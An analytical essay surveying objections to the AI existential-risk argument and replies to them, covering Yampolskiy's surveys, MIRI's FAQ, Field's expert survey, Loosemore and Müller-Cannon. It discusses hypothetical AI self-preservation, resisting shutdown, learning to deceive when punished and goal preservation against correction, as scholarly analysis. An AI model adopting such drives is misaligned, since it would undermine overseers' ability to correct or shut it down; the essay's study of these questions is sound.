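The harm version appears in an entry called "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic," where Yampolskiy cites Searle for the claim that a machine is unlikely to be malevolent unless someone explicitly programs it to be. Instead of replying to Searle there, he refers readers to a paper he wrote with Baum and Anthony Barrett, which analyzes some of Goertzel's ideas. He answers Searle's main premise briefly but correctly under "AI Can't be Conscious," where he says that the risk doesn't depend on whether a machine has experiences. He lists a view very close to Searle's, that an AI "can't generate its own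 goals because it is not conscious," among objections to analyze in future work.

His introduction contains a better answer to the harm version, though he doesn't connect the two. He writes that someone could build a malevolent AI on purpose, and that it seems nothing could be done to prevent this. Anyone who says that an AI would harm people only if someone programmed it to has already accepted that someone could program it that way. So the harm version isn't very comforting even if it is true. This answer changes the subject, though, because the risk argument is about catastrophes that nobody intends.

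Yampolskiy responds to the drives version by quoting LeCun and replying that he dismisses research showing that such drives "do appear due to game theoretic and economic reasons." That research is Omohundro's 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, which is the right paper to cite, but "do appear" is too strong. Omohundro gave reasons to expect the drives but had no advanced machines to observe them in. In the same quotation, LeCun also makes the engineer version of the objection, saying that only very careless engineers would leave out obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy's reply does not address this.

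Yampolskiy comes closer to the engineer version in an entry on the blogger Alexander Kruel. Kruel argued that AI is a product of research and development, so each new generation has to be better at understanding and doing what humans mean, or it will fail in testing or in the market. Yampolskiy replies that "being better doesn't mean being perfect or even great" and that almost all existing software shows how poor development can be. Elsewhere in the survey, he points out that software companies make customers sign away any guarantee of reliability and that internet-connected household devices are notoriously insecure.

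This is probably his strongest rebuttal, because people can check the quality of software. It isn't decisive, since companies take more care over some products than others, and a critic could say that they would build a superintelligence as carefully as an airliner, not a cheap webcam. Yampolskiy also doesn't mention that Kruel's argument supplies the added premise that the meaning version needs, since developers would discard machines that understood their makers' intentions but didn't act on them.

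Yampolskiy titles his entry on the meaning version "If AI is as Capable as You Say, it Will not Make Dumb Mistakes." He cites Loosemore, then answers that an AI could be "a very powerful optimizer" without sharing humanity's goals. He is right to separate intelligence from good aims, but critics who think real intelligence would include acting on its makers' intentions already reject that separation, and he gives them no argument for it beyond two references.

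Yampolskiy cites the same two references in his answer to "Superintelligence is Benevolence," the one ethical entry that involves programmed goals. Some people reason that humans became gentler as their societies advanced, so a superintelligence would also be kind and would not develop goals that nobody explicitly programmed into it. He replies that superintelligence doesn't imply benevolence, and that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis directly demonstrates this.

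If the orthogonality thesis is true, it refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but not the claim about unprogrammed goals. Pinker defends that second claim with something very like orthogonality, arguing that being smart is different from wanting anything. To answer him, Yampolskiy would need instrumental convergence, which he discusses only under the drives version.

"Demonstrates" is also a strong word for a disputed thesis. One of the two references is a paper by Stuart Armstrong arguing for the thesis. The other is *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, by Yampolskiy, James Miller and Olle Häggström. That paper is an odd choice as proof, although the title of the published version mentions only the "strong" orthogonality thesis, so its argument may be compatible with a weaker form.

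### Sorting by type of mistake

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) covers far more material, with a bibliography of 139 items. It sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved" under ten headings, the last of which is "Miscellaneous" and has a subheading that includes the word "Clueless." Some headings describe an error in reasoning, such as "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry." Others, such as "Something Else Takes Priority," only state what the skeptic believes.

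They repeat several of Yampolskiy's earlier rebuttals almost word for word, including the one about game theory and economics. They also add their own replies, some of which are improvements.

One is their answer to an online post, *No Basic AI Drives*, whose writer argued that a machine would have no incentive to improve itself unless someone gave it that desire. They reply that a machine might upgrade itself to reach whatever goal it has. They add an example from Omohundro, in which a machine programmed with a revulsion to improving itself would still have a reason to look for another way to get the same benefits without triggering the revulsion. This explains how an unwanted drive could arise, which Yampolskiy's one-line reply to LeCun did not.

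Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy give a much weaker answer to S. Jackisch, who published a rebuttal to Omohundro in 2016. Jackisch says Omohundro never explains how a machine would acquire drives without something like the machinery that produces them in living things. Jackisch adds that a machine might build tools instead of modifying itself, settle for results that are good enough, or leave resources alone if it could reach its goal without them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that these are "alternative methods for machines to dominate." But a machine that settles for "good enough" and takes no extra resources isn't dominating anyone. Jackisch may be wrong about what machines would do, but their reply doesn't show that.

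#### Commands and robot dogs

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who study the ethics of computing, come close to the harm version in a 2017 paper. They argue that a machine can act only if its software contains a command to act and that command controls some physical part. They make this point in response to one of Yampolskiy's own examples, in which a robot meant to promote happiness does unintended harm. They say the instruction for the harmful act must have been in the robot's memory.

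Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mostly reply that an AI with internet access could do great damage without a body. This addresses the physical part of the objection but neglects the part about commands. A better reply would be that software can contain a general instruction to search for whatever works. A chess program has no command to sacrifice its queen on the twentieth move, but it may do so if its search finds that the sacrifice wins.

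Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy do better with another of Johnson and Verdicchio's examples, in which AIBO, a robot dog, accidentally harms a child. Johnson and Verdicchio say that the designers who gave the dog the goal of saving battery power and the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy focus on the words "should have." If designers can forget about obstacles, a robot can hurt a child although nobody programmed it to hurt anyone. This refutes the harm version as a claim about all machines, but it doesn't affect Johnson and Verdicchio's main point, that the designers are responsible.

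#### Testing and common sense

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky didn't take horror stories about AI seriously, because he expected people to test such systems thoroughly before using them widely. His argument is part of the engineer version of the objection, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy give it a relevant answer. They point out that some faults appear only after a product is in use, as with self-driving cars, and that developers may rush to sell.

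They are less convincing against the writer Magnus Vinding, who thinks people worried about AI underestimate how hard programmers already work to make software do what they intend. They reply that a machine could adopt harmful strategies nobody programmed because those strategies help it reach its goal. That is true of strategies nobody foresaw, but Vinding could answer that finding unforeseen behavior is a large part of a programmer's job.

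They state the essential point about the meaning version more clearly than Yampolskiy did alone: "knowing what we really want can be different from *doing* what we really want." A swindler understands his victim's wishes very well. The example shows that understanding doesn't guarantee obedience in humans, but it leaves open whether engineers could build machines in which the two go together.

They also discuss Pinker's claim that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence. They think countless examples of bad human behavior disprove this, but the examples don't, because a person who behaves badly may be satisfying his own conflicting goals well. Their answer to Loosemore is more relevant. Loosemore says a machine prone to such disastrous behavior would be too unstable to become very intelligent. They reply that a machine competently carrying out the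 wrong goal could be extremely stable, which may be right, but they give no argument for it.

#### Objections to the utility-maximizer picture

Neither survey has a separate entry for the design version. The closest matches in the later survey are complaints about utility functions and goals, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy divide among three headings.

They cite a conversation with the computer scientist Bryce Wiedenbeck under "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry," for the complaint that utility functions are too narrow to lead to AGI and that future systems will be too different from present ones for anyone to work on AGI now. They group this with other doubts about the path to AGI and reply that "this may be true," but that developing safety mechanisms will take all the time available. This doesn't answer the complaint, because if nobody knows what the machine will be like,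 an early start may produce safety mechanisms for the wrong kind of machine.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy put a remark by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, under "Negative Anthropocentricism," a term they coined. Shah expects AI systems to pursue goals roughly as humans do, with rules of thumb, and not to maximize a utility function. He doubts they will divide neatly into a goal and the intelligence that serves it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI systems can be complete optimizers even though humans aren't. That may be true, but Shah was predicting what people will actually build. They also reply that systems without a single utility function could still be dangerous, which is a better argument because it doesn't depend on the view Shah rejects.

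The survey cites Shah again under "Miscellaneous," for an essay arguing that a superintelligence need not have goals, and replies that people build AI systems to have goals now and will probably continue to. This is a sensible reply about the near future, but much depends on what "goal" means. Engineers give a system a target in training, but the trained system may pursue something else or nothing so definite.

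The survey puts Goertzel's complaint that making paperclips is a "stupid goal" under the same heading. He suggests that a machine brought up to cooperate with people might reject such a goal, and that people should nudge its development in the right direction. The survey answers that the whole field is trying to build AI safely, so its position is closer to Goertzel's than its format suggests.

### The versions compared

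The three schemes match the five versions unevenly. Russell's column refers to the lists in his slides, not to everything in his book.

| Version | Russell | Yampolskiy | Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Gap: no clear match | Technical: "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic" | "We Will Be in Control"; "Negative Anthropocentricism" |
| Drives | Oversimplified solution: leave out "human" goals | Technical: drives "Have to be Programmed In"; ethical: "Superintelligence is Benevolence" | "We Will Be in Control"; "Giving Up on Even Trying"; "Negative Anthropocentricism" |
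| Engineer | Gap: no clear match | No entry of its own; part of the technical entries on LeCun and Kruel | "We Will Be in Control"; "Giving Up on Even Trying"; "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion" |
| Meaning | Partial match: smarter machines will have better goals | Technical: "it Will not Make Dumb Mistakes" | "'Something' Is Impossible Illusion"; "Negative Anthropocentricism" |
| Design | Gap: no clear match | Gap: the technical entry on Kruel comes closest | No entry of its own; parts under "We Are Unsure," "Negative Anthropocentricism" and "Miscellaneous" |

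Russell's partial match for the meaning version comes from 2024 class slides at Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, that repeat many of his items. One item is the argument that more intelligent humans tend to have more altruistic goals, so superintelligent machines will too. The match is only partial because a machine could understand its instructions perfectly without being altruistic.

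The design version fares worst, and Russell's general view of AI may explain why. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) says that AI has always worked by designing systems "to optimize a fixed, known objective." People who hold the design version think this describes real AI poorly. The phrase fits the reward that engineers choose for training better than it fits what the trained system ends up doing. Someone who takes Russell's description for granted probably won't think to list its critics separately.

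The last column also shows that some versions fall under more than one of Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's headings. The drives version falls under three, and Pinker's remarks are also spread across several. "Negative Anthropocentricism" is especially hard to apply. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy introduce it as the mistake of claiming that machines can never have certain human qualities, but Shah and the critics who expect AI to have common sense think it will resemble humans. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that projecting human traits onto machines is also unfounded, but then the heading covers opposite beliefs and does little to explain what is wrong with either.

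### What a list of errors leaves out

Classifying every objection as a mistake leaves no category for objections that are partly right. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy admit that the complaint about present methods may be true, but they still classify it as mistaken thinking. They treat Shah's remarks the same way, although he works on AI safety and his disagreement is about what kind of system to expect. He thinks there is about a 90 percent chance that things will go well by default, which leaves a large risk by most standards. The headings therefore don't show which objections experts take seriously.

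Some of their general arguments would defeat any objection. They say that comparing AI with humans often "raises risk, irrespective of whether the entity is closer or further away in familiarity." A machine that resembles humans might be as dangerous as humans, and an unfamiliar one would be hard to predict. Both worries are reasonable, but together they mean that nothing a critic says about how closely a machine resembles humans could count in favor of safety.

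They also argue that even a very low chance of human extinction calls for serious precautions. A critic would then have to show that the chance is zero, which nobody can do with any version of the programmed-goal objection. Elsewhere they mention Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God, and concede that it isn't convincing.

The survey also makes it easy to lose track of who said what. It criticizes skeptics for calling some things impossible while treating the outcomes they want as guaranteed. That is a contradiction only if the same person said both. The survey combines the views of philosophers, engineers, journalists and bloggers, so the two claims may come from different people.

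Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite an essay by Philip Trammell that describes a related problem. People who find the first arguments for AI risk unconvincing usually stop reading, so only those who were already persuaded go on to the deeper arguments. These believers then feel very secure in their view because nearly everyone who knows the subject well agrees with them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy suggest that this may explain why so many poor skeptical arguments circulate. But Trammell's point should also make believers cautious, since agreement among the people who kept reading is weak evidence that those who stopped were wrong.

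Yampolskiy shows some awareness of this danger in his own survey. He admits that he would benefit if AI safety research flourished, and he credits early skeptics of AI with improving the field by doubting its grand predictions. He also suggests that juries of scientists from other fields could evaluate the evidence for particular claims. Such a jury would need to hear each objection in its strongest form from someone who believes it, but his survey gives most objections only a paragraph.

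## Replies that call it a misreading

Yampolskiy treats the programmed-goal objection mainly as a false belief about machines. Other defenders of the risk argument reply that skeptics are attacking a claim nobody made. To support that charge, they have to find a claim that a skeptic attributes to Omohundro or Bostrom but that neither made.

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum lists "the structure of AI goals" among the subjects of misinformation and cites three replies to skeptics. Their authors all suspect that the skeptics have not read enough, but they correct different beliefs about goals. None of the replies answers the complaint that the risk argument assumes a programmer writes a single goal into the AI.

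### Three replies about goals

Muehlhauser's 2014 essay for MIRI lists three misconceptions, the first of which is about forecasting. The physicist Lee Smolin had read the case for concern as a prediction from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Muehlhauser answers that neither MIRI nor Bostrom argues this way.

The other two misconceptions are about goals. Pinker asked why robots would want to take over the world, and Muehlhauser replied that doing so would serve "almost any possible goal function." Kevin Kelly described a scenario in which an AI selfishly makes itself unalterable, and he couldn't see what the AI would gain. Muehlhauser answered with Bostrom's point about machines keeping their present goals. He added in a footnote that a machine might accept a change from someone it strongly trusted to do the job better, though he didn't think a superhuman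 AI would see people that way.

Muehlhauser has a good case against Kelly, who called this "the usual scary scenario" and found its logic unclear. Bostrom had published the logic two years earlier, so Kelly was criticizing an argument he didn't know, unless he had some other version in mind.

Muehlhauser raises the meaning version in a single parenthesis, asking on a skeptic's behalf whether a machine would be smart enough to realize that its makers never intended the goal they gave it. He then refers readers to chapter 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for an answer. He doesn't call the question a misconception, so Baum can't rely on this essay to show that the meaning version is misinformation.

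*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) is a reply to an article by Michael Shermer. Shermer had argued that people who fear an "evil" superintelligence project traits such as vengeance onto computers, and that no programmer would bother to include such traits. Torres calls this argument "a jumble of misconstrued ideas" and answers that serious experts worry about a machine whose goals differ from ours, not an evil one. People who build suburbs destroy ant colonies without hating ants, and a superintelligence might destroy humanity in the same way.

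This answers Shermer's point about evil but mostly doesn't address his point about programmers. Torres doesn't explain that a machine could come to seek resources or survival without anyone programming it to. Torres presents the danger as people failing to "load the right value system." A car told only to reach the airport as quickly as possible might run someone over or deliver its passenger covered in vomit, so its makers would also have to load rules against reckless driving and shortcuts through farm fields. Getting humanity's values 90 percent right wouldn't be enough either, just as dialing nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly doesn't reach a person who is 90 percent similar to the right one.

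The phone number example illustrates what Torres believes about values but doesn't support it, since many things still work when they are 90 percent right. The airport story is also open to the meaning version of the objection. Taxi drivers hear "as fast as you can" every day and don't cut across fields, so a skeptic can fairly ask why a machine much cleverer than a taxi driver would need a list of rules. Someone who had read only Torres, and understood Torres correctly, would think the risk argument was about programmers who leave something off the list.

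Olle Häggström provides the best evidence that a skeptic ignored the argument. Pinker gave the opening lecture at a workshop on AI in Brussels on October 19, 2017, held by the European Parliament's panel on science and technology (STOA, 2018). Häggström, who was a panelist at the workshop, reports two of Pinker's remarks about goals in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* (2017).

Pinker first asked why anyone would program a machine with bad goals, and suggested that people just not do that. Häggström replies that this is essentially the idea of "Friendly AI," Yudkowsky's term for AI that has a good effect on humanity, and that Pinker doesn't appreciate how difficult it is. The two agree about what engineers should do but disagree about how hard it would be, so Häggström isn't really accusing Pinker of a misreading.

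Pinker then asked why anyone would be stupid enough to program in self-preservation at all costs. This annoyed Häggström, because about 20 minutes earlier he had explained to the same meeting how self-preservation would probably emerge without anyone programming it in. Pinker's question presupposes that someone would have to program it in, which Häggström had just denied. Häggström does not report that Pinker gave any reason to reject his explanation.

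The words "at all costs" also change the claim. In Omohundro's account, a machine protects itself because surviving helps it achieve its goal. A paperclip machine that had used up all other metal would have a reason to let itself be melted down for the last few paperclips. A machine that protected itself at all costs would have survival as a final goal, which the risk argument doesn't imply. If Pinker put it this way, he was attacking something Häggström hadn't said. But the phrase comes from Häggström's paraphrase, and Häggström was writing as an irritated opponent.

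### Programming in the defenders' own words

Both skeptics and defenders use the language of programming. Ariel Conn's *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (2016), written for the Future of Life Institute, an organization that works on risks from AI, replies to two magazine articles. Conn writes that what an AI wants to do "is dependent on what it is programmed to do." Taken alone, this is the assumption behind the drives version of the objection, and a skeptic could quote it against Omohundro.

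Conn was answering the science writer Michael Chorost, who had claimed that an AI can't want anything until it has feelings. She points out that Microsoft Office marks misspelled words without caring about spelling, and that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, tries to win without any desire to. In this context "programmed" mostly means "not felt." In another of her examples, a robot that ranks reaching its destination above keeping to its path finds a way around an obstacle, although its programmers specified only the ranking, not the detour. She also suggests that punishing an AI might teach it to deceive people, which nobody would have programmed either.

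Torres uses similar language to answer the same claim, which Shermer had borrowed from Chorost. Torres writes that a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to hit its target, and that a superintelligence that makes paperclips "will simply do what it's told." The dispute about feelings probably explains much of this wording, because the easiest way to show that a machine can act without feelings is to point to ordinary software, which does what its programmers wrote. The answer works well against Chorost, but it also gives skeptics a reason to think defenders believe all of a machine's goals are programmed.

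MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which MIRI describes as current only to 2013, contains both harmless and more troublesome uses of this language. In one passage, a superintelligence "programmed to maximize human happiness" finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a utopia for them. Replacing the word "programmed" can show whether it is an illustration or a premise. A machine *trained* to make people happy could also end up rewiring them, if training had left it with a similarly crude goal. The programming is therefore only an illustration, but the crude goal is a premise, because without it the machine has no reason to prefer the jars.

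The FAQ also lists "literalness" as a feature of any superintelligence. MIRI first explains that such a machine would decide according to its mechanisms, not its designers' hopes, which is true of both trained and programmed machines. But MIRI adds that the machine "will act only on precise specifications of rules and values," and this claim fails the replacement test. A system trained on examples need not contain a precise specification of its values, so the claim describes one kind of machine, not every superintelligence. MIRI uses the claim as a premise in explaining why common safety proposals are likely to fail. Someone who holds the design version and objects to the claim has read it correctly.

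Later in the same FAQ, MIRI contradicts that picture by discussing goals that aren't written by hand, which a skeptic who read only the earlier part would miss. It says that many designs would have no "slot" for a goal. A machine built with neural networks or reinforcement learning would end up with some goal, but its makers might find it very difficult to predict which. MIRI also considers teaching a machine morality from examples, and warns that it might learn the wrong principle. It illustrates this with a parable about a machine trained to recognize camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the machine learned to recognize cloudy weather.

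Whether a charge of misreading is fair can depend on which edition the critic read. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore quotes the passage about happiness from MIRI's FAQ as an example of the reasoning he opposes. In his quotation, the machine was "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity." In the version of the FAQ that MIRI last modified in November 2015, the machine has only "superficially benevolent motivations."

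The word "superficially" weakens Loosemore's complaint considerably. A truly benevolent machine would hardly rewire people to sit in jars, so the wording he quotes comes close to contradicting itself, but a superficially benevolent machine might well do it. Someone could still disagree with Loosemore about how AI works, but he did not invent the position he attacks.

MIRI has also stated the risk argument without mentioning programming or assuming anything about where an agent's goals come from. According to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), there is no reason to expect artificial agents to share human motives such as a lust for power, but "nearly all goals can be better met with more resources."

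In a later FAQ about its work, MIRI describes research into how to specify systems that "reliably pursue some fixed goal." MIRI presents this as something researchers still have to learn how to do, though a hasty reader could take it as a forecast that advanced AI will have a fixed goal. MIRI lists giving systems the *intended* goals as a further problem. Like critics who hold the design version, MIRI doesn't think engineers can simply write a goal into an advanced machine.

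### What the charge has to prove

To prove a misreading, a defender needs more than a quotation in which Bostrom says something different from the critic. The critic must be describing somebody's argument, not just giving an opinion about machines. It also matters whose argument it is, because a critic of the "literalness" passage and a critic of the research agenda are answering different claims. Yampolskiy's "skeptics of a strawman" are wrong only if they treat a refutation of somebody's weak argument as a refutation of Bostrom. Finally, the argument must still work without the claim under attack. Critics can fairly attack an assumption that nobody wrote down if the argument depends on it.

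The harm version of the objection can be a misreading. Searle was reviewing Bostrom's book, so he was clearly answering Bostrom's argument. If he thought a machine would need malice to be dangerous in the way Bostrom describes, he missed the point of the paperclip story. The drives version can be a misreading too, as Pinker's question in Brussels suggests. But a critic who says "Omohundro thinks these drives would emerge unaided, and I doubt it" has represented Omohundro accurately.

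The charge of misreading doesn't fit the engineer version, which disputes a step the argument needs whether or not Bostrom wrote anything about careless engineers. It also fits the meaning version poorly, since Muehlhauser and Bostrom both treat that objection as a question they have to answer. Whether it fits the design version depends on which of MIRI's passages the critic has in mind.

### Whether experts know the ideas

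Torres quotes an AI safety researcher who begged someone to tell Pinker to read "anything on the issue that isn't a news story." Complaints like this are common, but few people have tried to measure how much skeptics know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and about 10 percent responded.

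Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well."

| Term | Subject | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than humans) | AI safety | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% |
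| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what a wiser humanity would want) | AI safety | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% |

Field's abstract understates how many respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. He writes there that only 21 percent "had heard of" it, but his results section gives 21 percent as the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent or so must have known a little about it.

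People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data, and many machine learning researchers do this in their work. Yet 43 percent of Field's respondents had at most heard of the term. Some of those who didn't recognize "instrumental convergence" may likewise have known why a robot might resist being switched off.

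Field then asked respondents how much they agreed with nine statements he based on objections raised in interviews with AI experts. None of the statements is the claim that a machine has only the goals people program into it, but some are similar. In the table, an average of 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
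|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

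The third statement is nearly the opposite of the drives version, and about half of the respondents agreed with it, even though most were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence." Safety researchers were only slightly more likely to agree than academics and engineers. The groups differed far more over whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI. So the main disagreement in this sample may be about whether people could keep control of such a machine, rather than whether it would develop unprogrammed drives.

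The figures for safety researchers need particular caution. Field reports that this group made up 9.3 percent of respondents, or about ten people, but all nine of its averages are consistent with only seven people answering. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that supported Field's research.

Field found that people who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among respondents familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41 percent of the others. Familiarity with the term also correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. That correlation accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers, although Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong.

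He suggests that some skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with it. Familiarity could also result from concern, since people who already find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it. A skeptic could likewise argue that concern comes from ignorance of how AI works, since Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning.

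*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) claims more than Field's evidence supports. It says he showed that experts' disagreement about the probability of doom "follows partly" from their varying exposure to safety ideas. Field measured agreement with nine statements, not estimates of the probability of doom, and a correlation can't show which belief follows from the other.

Field also ran an experiment that could have given better evidence of cause and effect. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not discuss existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their answers moved slightly toward concern, but not enough to rule out chance.

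If unfamiliarity were the main cause of skepticism, some reading might have reduced it. But this was a weak test. Each respondent spent less than five minutes on one text, and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text. Joy's essay was also mostly about other technologies. Field takes the result as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews that a short text won't change. That may be right, but it fits poorly with his suggestion that skeptics mainly lack information.

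Field acknowledges other limits, including the small sample and the possibility that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to reply. But he never asked respondents what the risk argument claims, which is the survey's biggest gap as evidence of misreading. A researcher could ask why, according to Bostrom, a machine might resist being switched off, and count how many respondents answer that someone would have programmed it to. Vael Gates's interviews with about 100 AI experts in 2022 may be more useful here, because Gates presented the standard arguments before asking for reactions. Field used 42 of these interviews, but only to collect objections for his survey.

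One of his respondents wrote in a comment that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that large language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. The respondent used the vocabulary of Bostrom's thesis to make a point closer to Pinker's, which suggests that some skeptics know at least part of the argument and draw a different conclusion from it.

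## Scholars who treat it as a serious objection

Several critics know the risk argument well and still think it is wrong about goals, though none of them considers AI harmless. Some defend the meaning version of the programmed-goal objection because they expect a very intelligent machine to see what is wrong with a badly chosen goal. Others are closer to the design version because they doubt that programmers could or would fix a superintelligence's goal in advance.

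### A machine that contradicts itself

Richard Loosemore's argument grew out of a dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who want a machine to make people happy. They train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then build a machine that tries to produce whatever the network classifies as a smile. The machine behaves well until it becomes superintelligent. It then discovers that the network also classifies molecular smiley faces as smiles, and fills the galaxy with them.

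Hibbard had dismissed Searle's point about malice, but he didn't believe this story either, because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was imagining a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads its own code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. He argued that a machine would do that only if something in its code caused it to.

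In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore tries to show that such a machine is impossible even without a ghost. His main example is a machine that wants people to be happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip by force. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can fail. Its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut some calculations short.
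2. If its makers protest that the dopamine plan is a mistake, that is overwhelming evidence that its reasoning has failed.
3. The machine in the story goes ahead anyway, so it must treat its own conclusions as infallible.
4. A machine that knows it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible contradicts itself. It would have made the same kind of error throughout its development and could never have become superintelligent.
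5. So no superintelligence would behave like the machine in the story.

Loosemore's objection is about consistency, and he insists that it doesn't assume machines will share human morality. So Yampolskiy doesn't answer it by replying that a powerful machine need not have humanity's goals. A defender has to explain how the machine could ignore the protests without contradicting itself.

An early commenter on the essay offered an explanation. Suppose the programmers try to define benevolence in code and get it wrong. The commenter calls this faulty definition B001. The machine may realize that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence, but it still pursues B001 because that is its goal. It doesn't have to think it is infallible, and it can even agree that the programmers made a mistake.

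Loosemore answered that this only repeats the view his essay refutes, but the essay doesn't refute it. All the sources of error he lists affect what the machine believes or how it calculates. A final goal isn't a belief about the world, so doubting its beliefs doesn't by itself give a machine a reason to drop its goal.

The contradiction would be real in a machine whose goal was to do what its makers intended. Such a machine would treat its written instructions as evidence of what its makers intended, and their protests as better evidence. Russell's robot, which is unsure what people want, works in much this way. Loosemore therefore has a good argument for building such machines, but he hasn't shown that every superintelligence would be one.

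Loosemore comes close to making that argument himself when he proposes "checking code," which would make the machine consult its programmers whenever a plan seemed to conflict with what they wanted. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but he warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why it wouldn't consult them first. This is a fair question, because a rule to ask first is different from a goal of maximizing satisfaction. But whether engineers would include such a rule and get it right is a question for the engineer version. Loosemore calls the necessary change "trivial" without showing how to make it.

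Loosemore also objects to the design he thinks Yudkowsky and Omohundro imagine, a logical machine with explicit goal statements and a formula for scoring outcomes. He prefers what he calls swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The goals of such a system would be spread throughout it, so one badly worded statement couldn't ruin everything. He says no logical machine has human-level general intelligence, while about seven billion human beings, whom he counts as swarm systems, do.

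The human example gives little support for the safety of this design, since some humans have been tyrants. Loosemore's description also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's example very well. The smiley-face machine uses a trained neural network to identify happiness, and it goes wrong because the training pictures included no molecular smiley faces. A system could have that fault without containing any goal statements.

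### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, look for the fault in the risk argument's use of the word "intelligence." They reduce the argument to two premises. One is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which they state without Bostrom's "almost." Their objection is as follows:

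1. The claim about losing control requires general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities at a human level or above.
2. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving whatever goals one has.
3. An argument is invalid if a key word changes its meaning between the premises.
4. So the two premises can't be combined to show that AI threatens humanity's existence.

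Müller and Cannon reply that if a defender insists on one meaning throughout, at least one premise is false, because a machine able to reflect on its goals might not keep just any goal.

Müller and Cannon illustrate their point with a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Defenders of the risk argument suppose it would realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they don't suppose it would realize that killing all humans is bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon ask why its insights should stop there, and write that "the line seems to be arbitrary."

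The best reply is Häggström's (2021) *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that the Go machine could consider whether killing people is bad, but doubts it would conclude that killing is bad. Intelligence includes the ability to reject false statements, so a more intelligent machine would be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go," killing people isn't bad, other things being equal. If it means "against the Ten Commandments," the machine may agree that killing is bad and still not care.

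Häggström also explains why reflection would rarely change the machine's goal. The machine needs a standard for comparing goals, and while it is comparing them, that standard is still its old goal. A paperclip machine that considers protecting ecosystems instead will therefore judge both options by how many paperclips they lead to, and will usually go on making paperclips.

There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a stronger machine captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips. The paperclip machine gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

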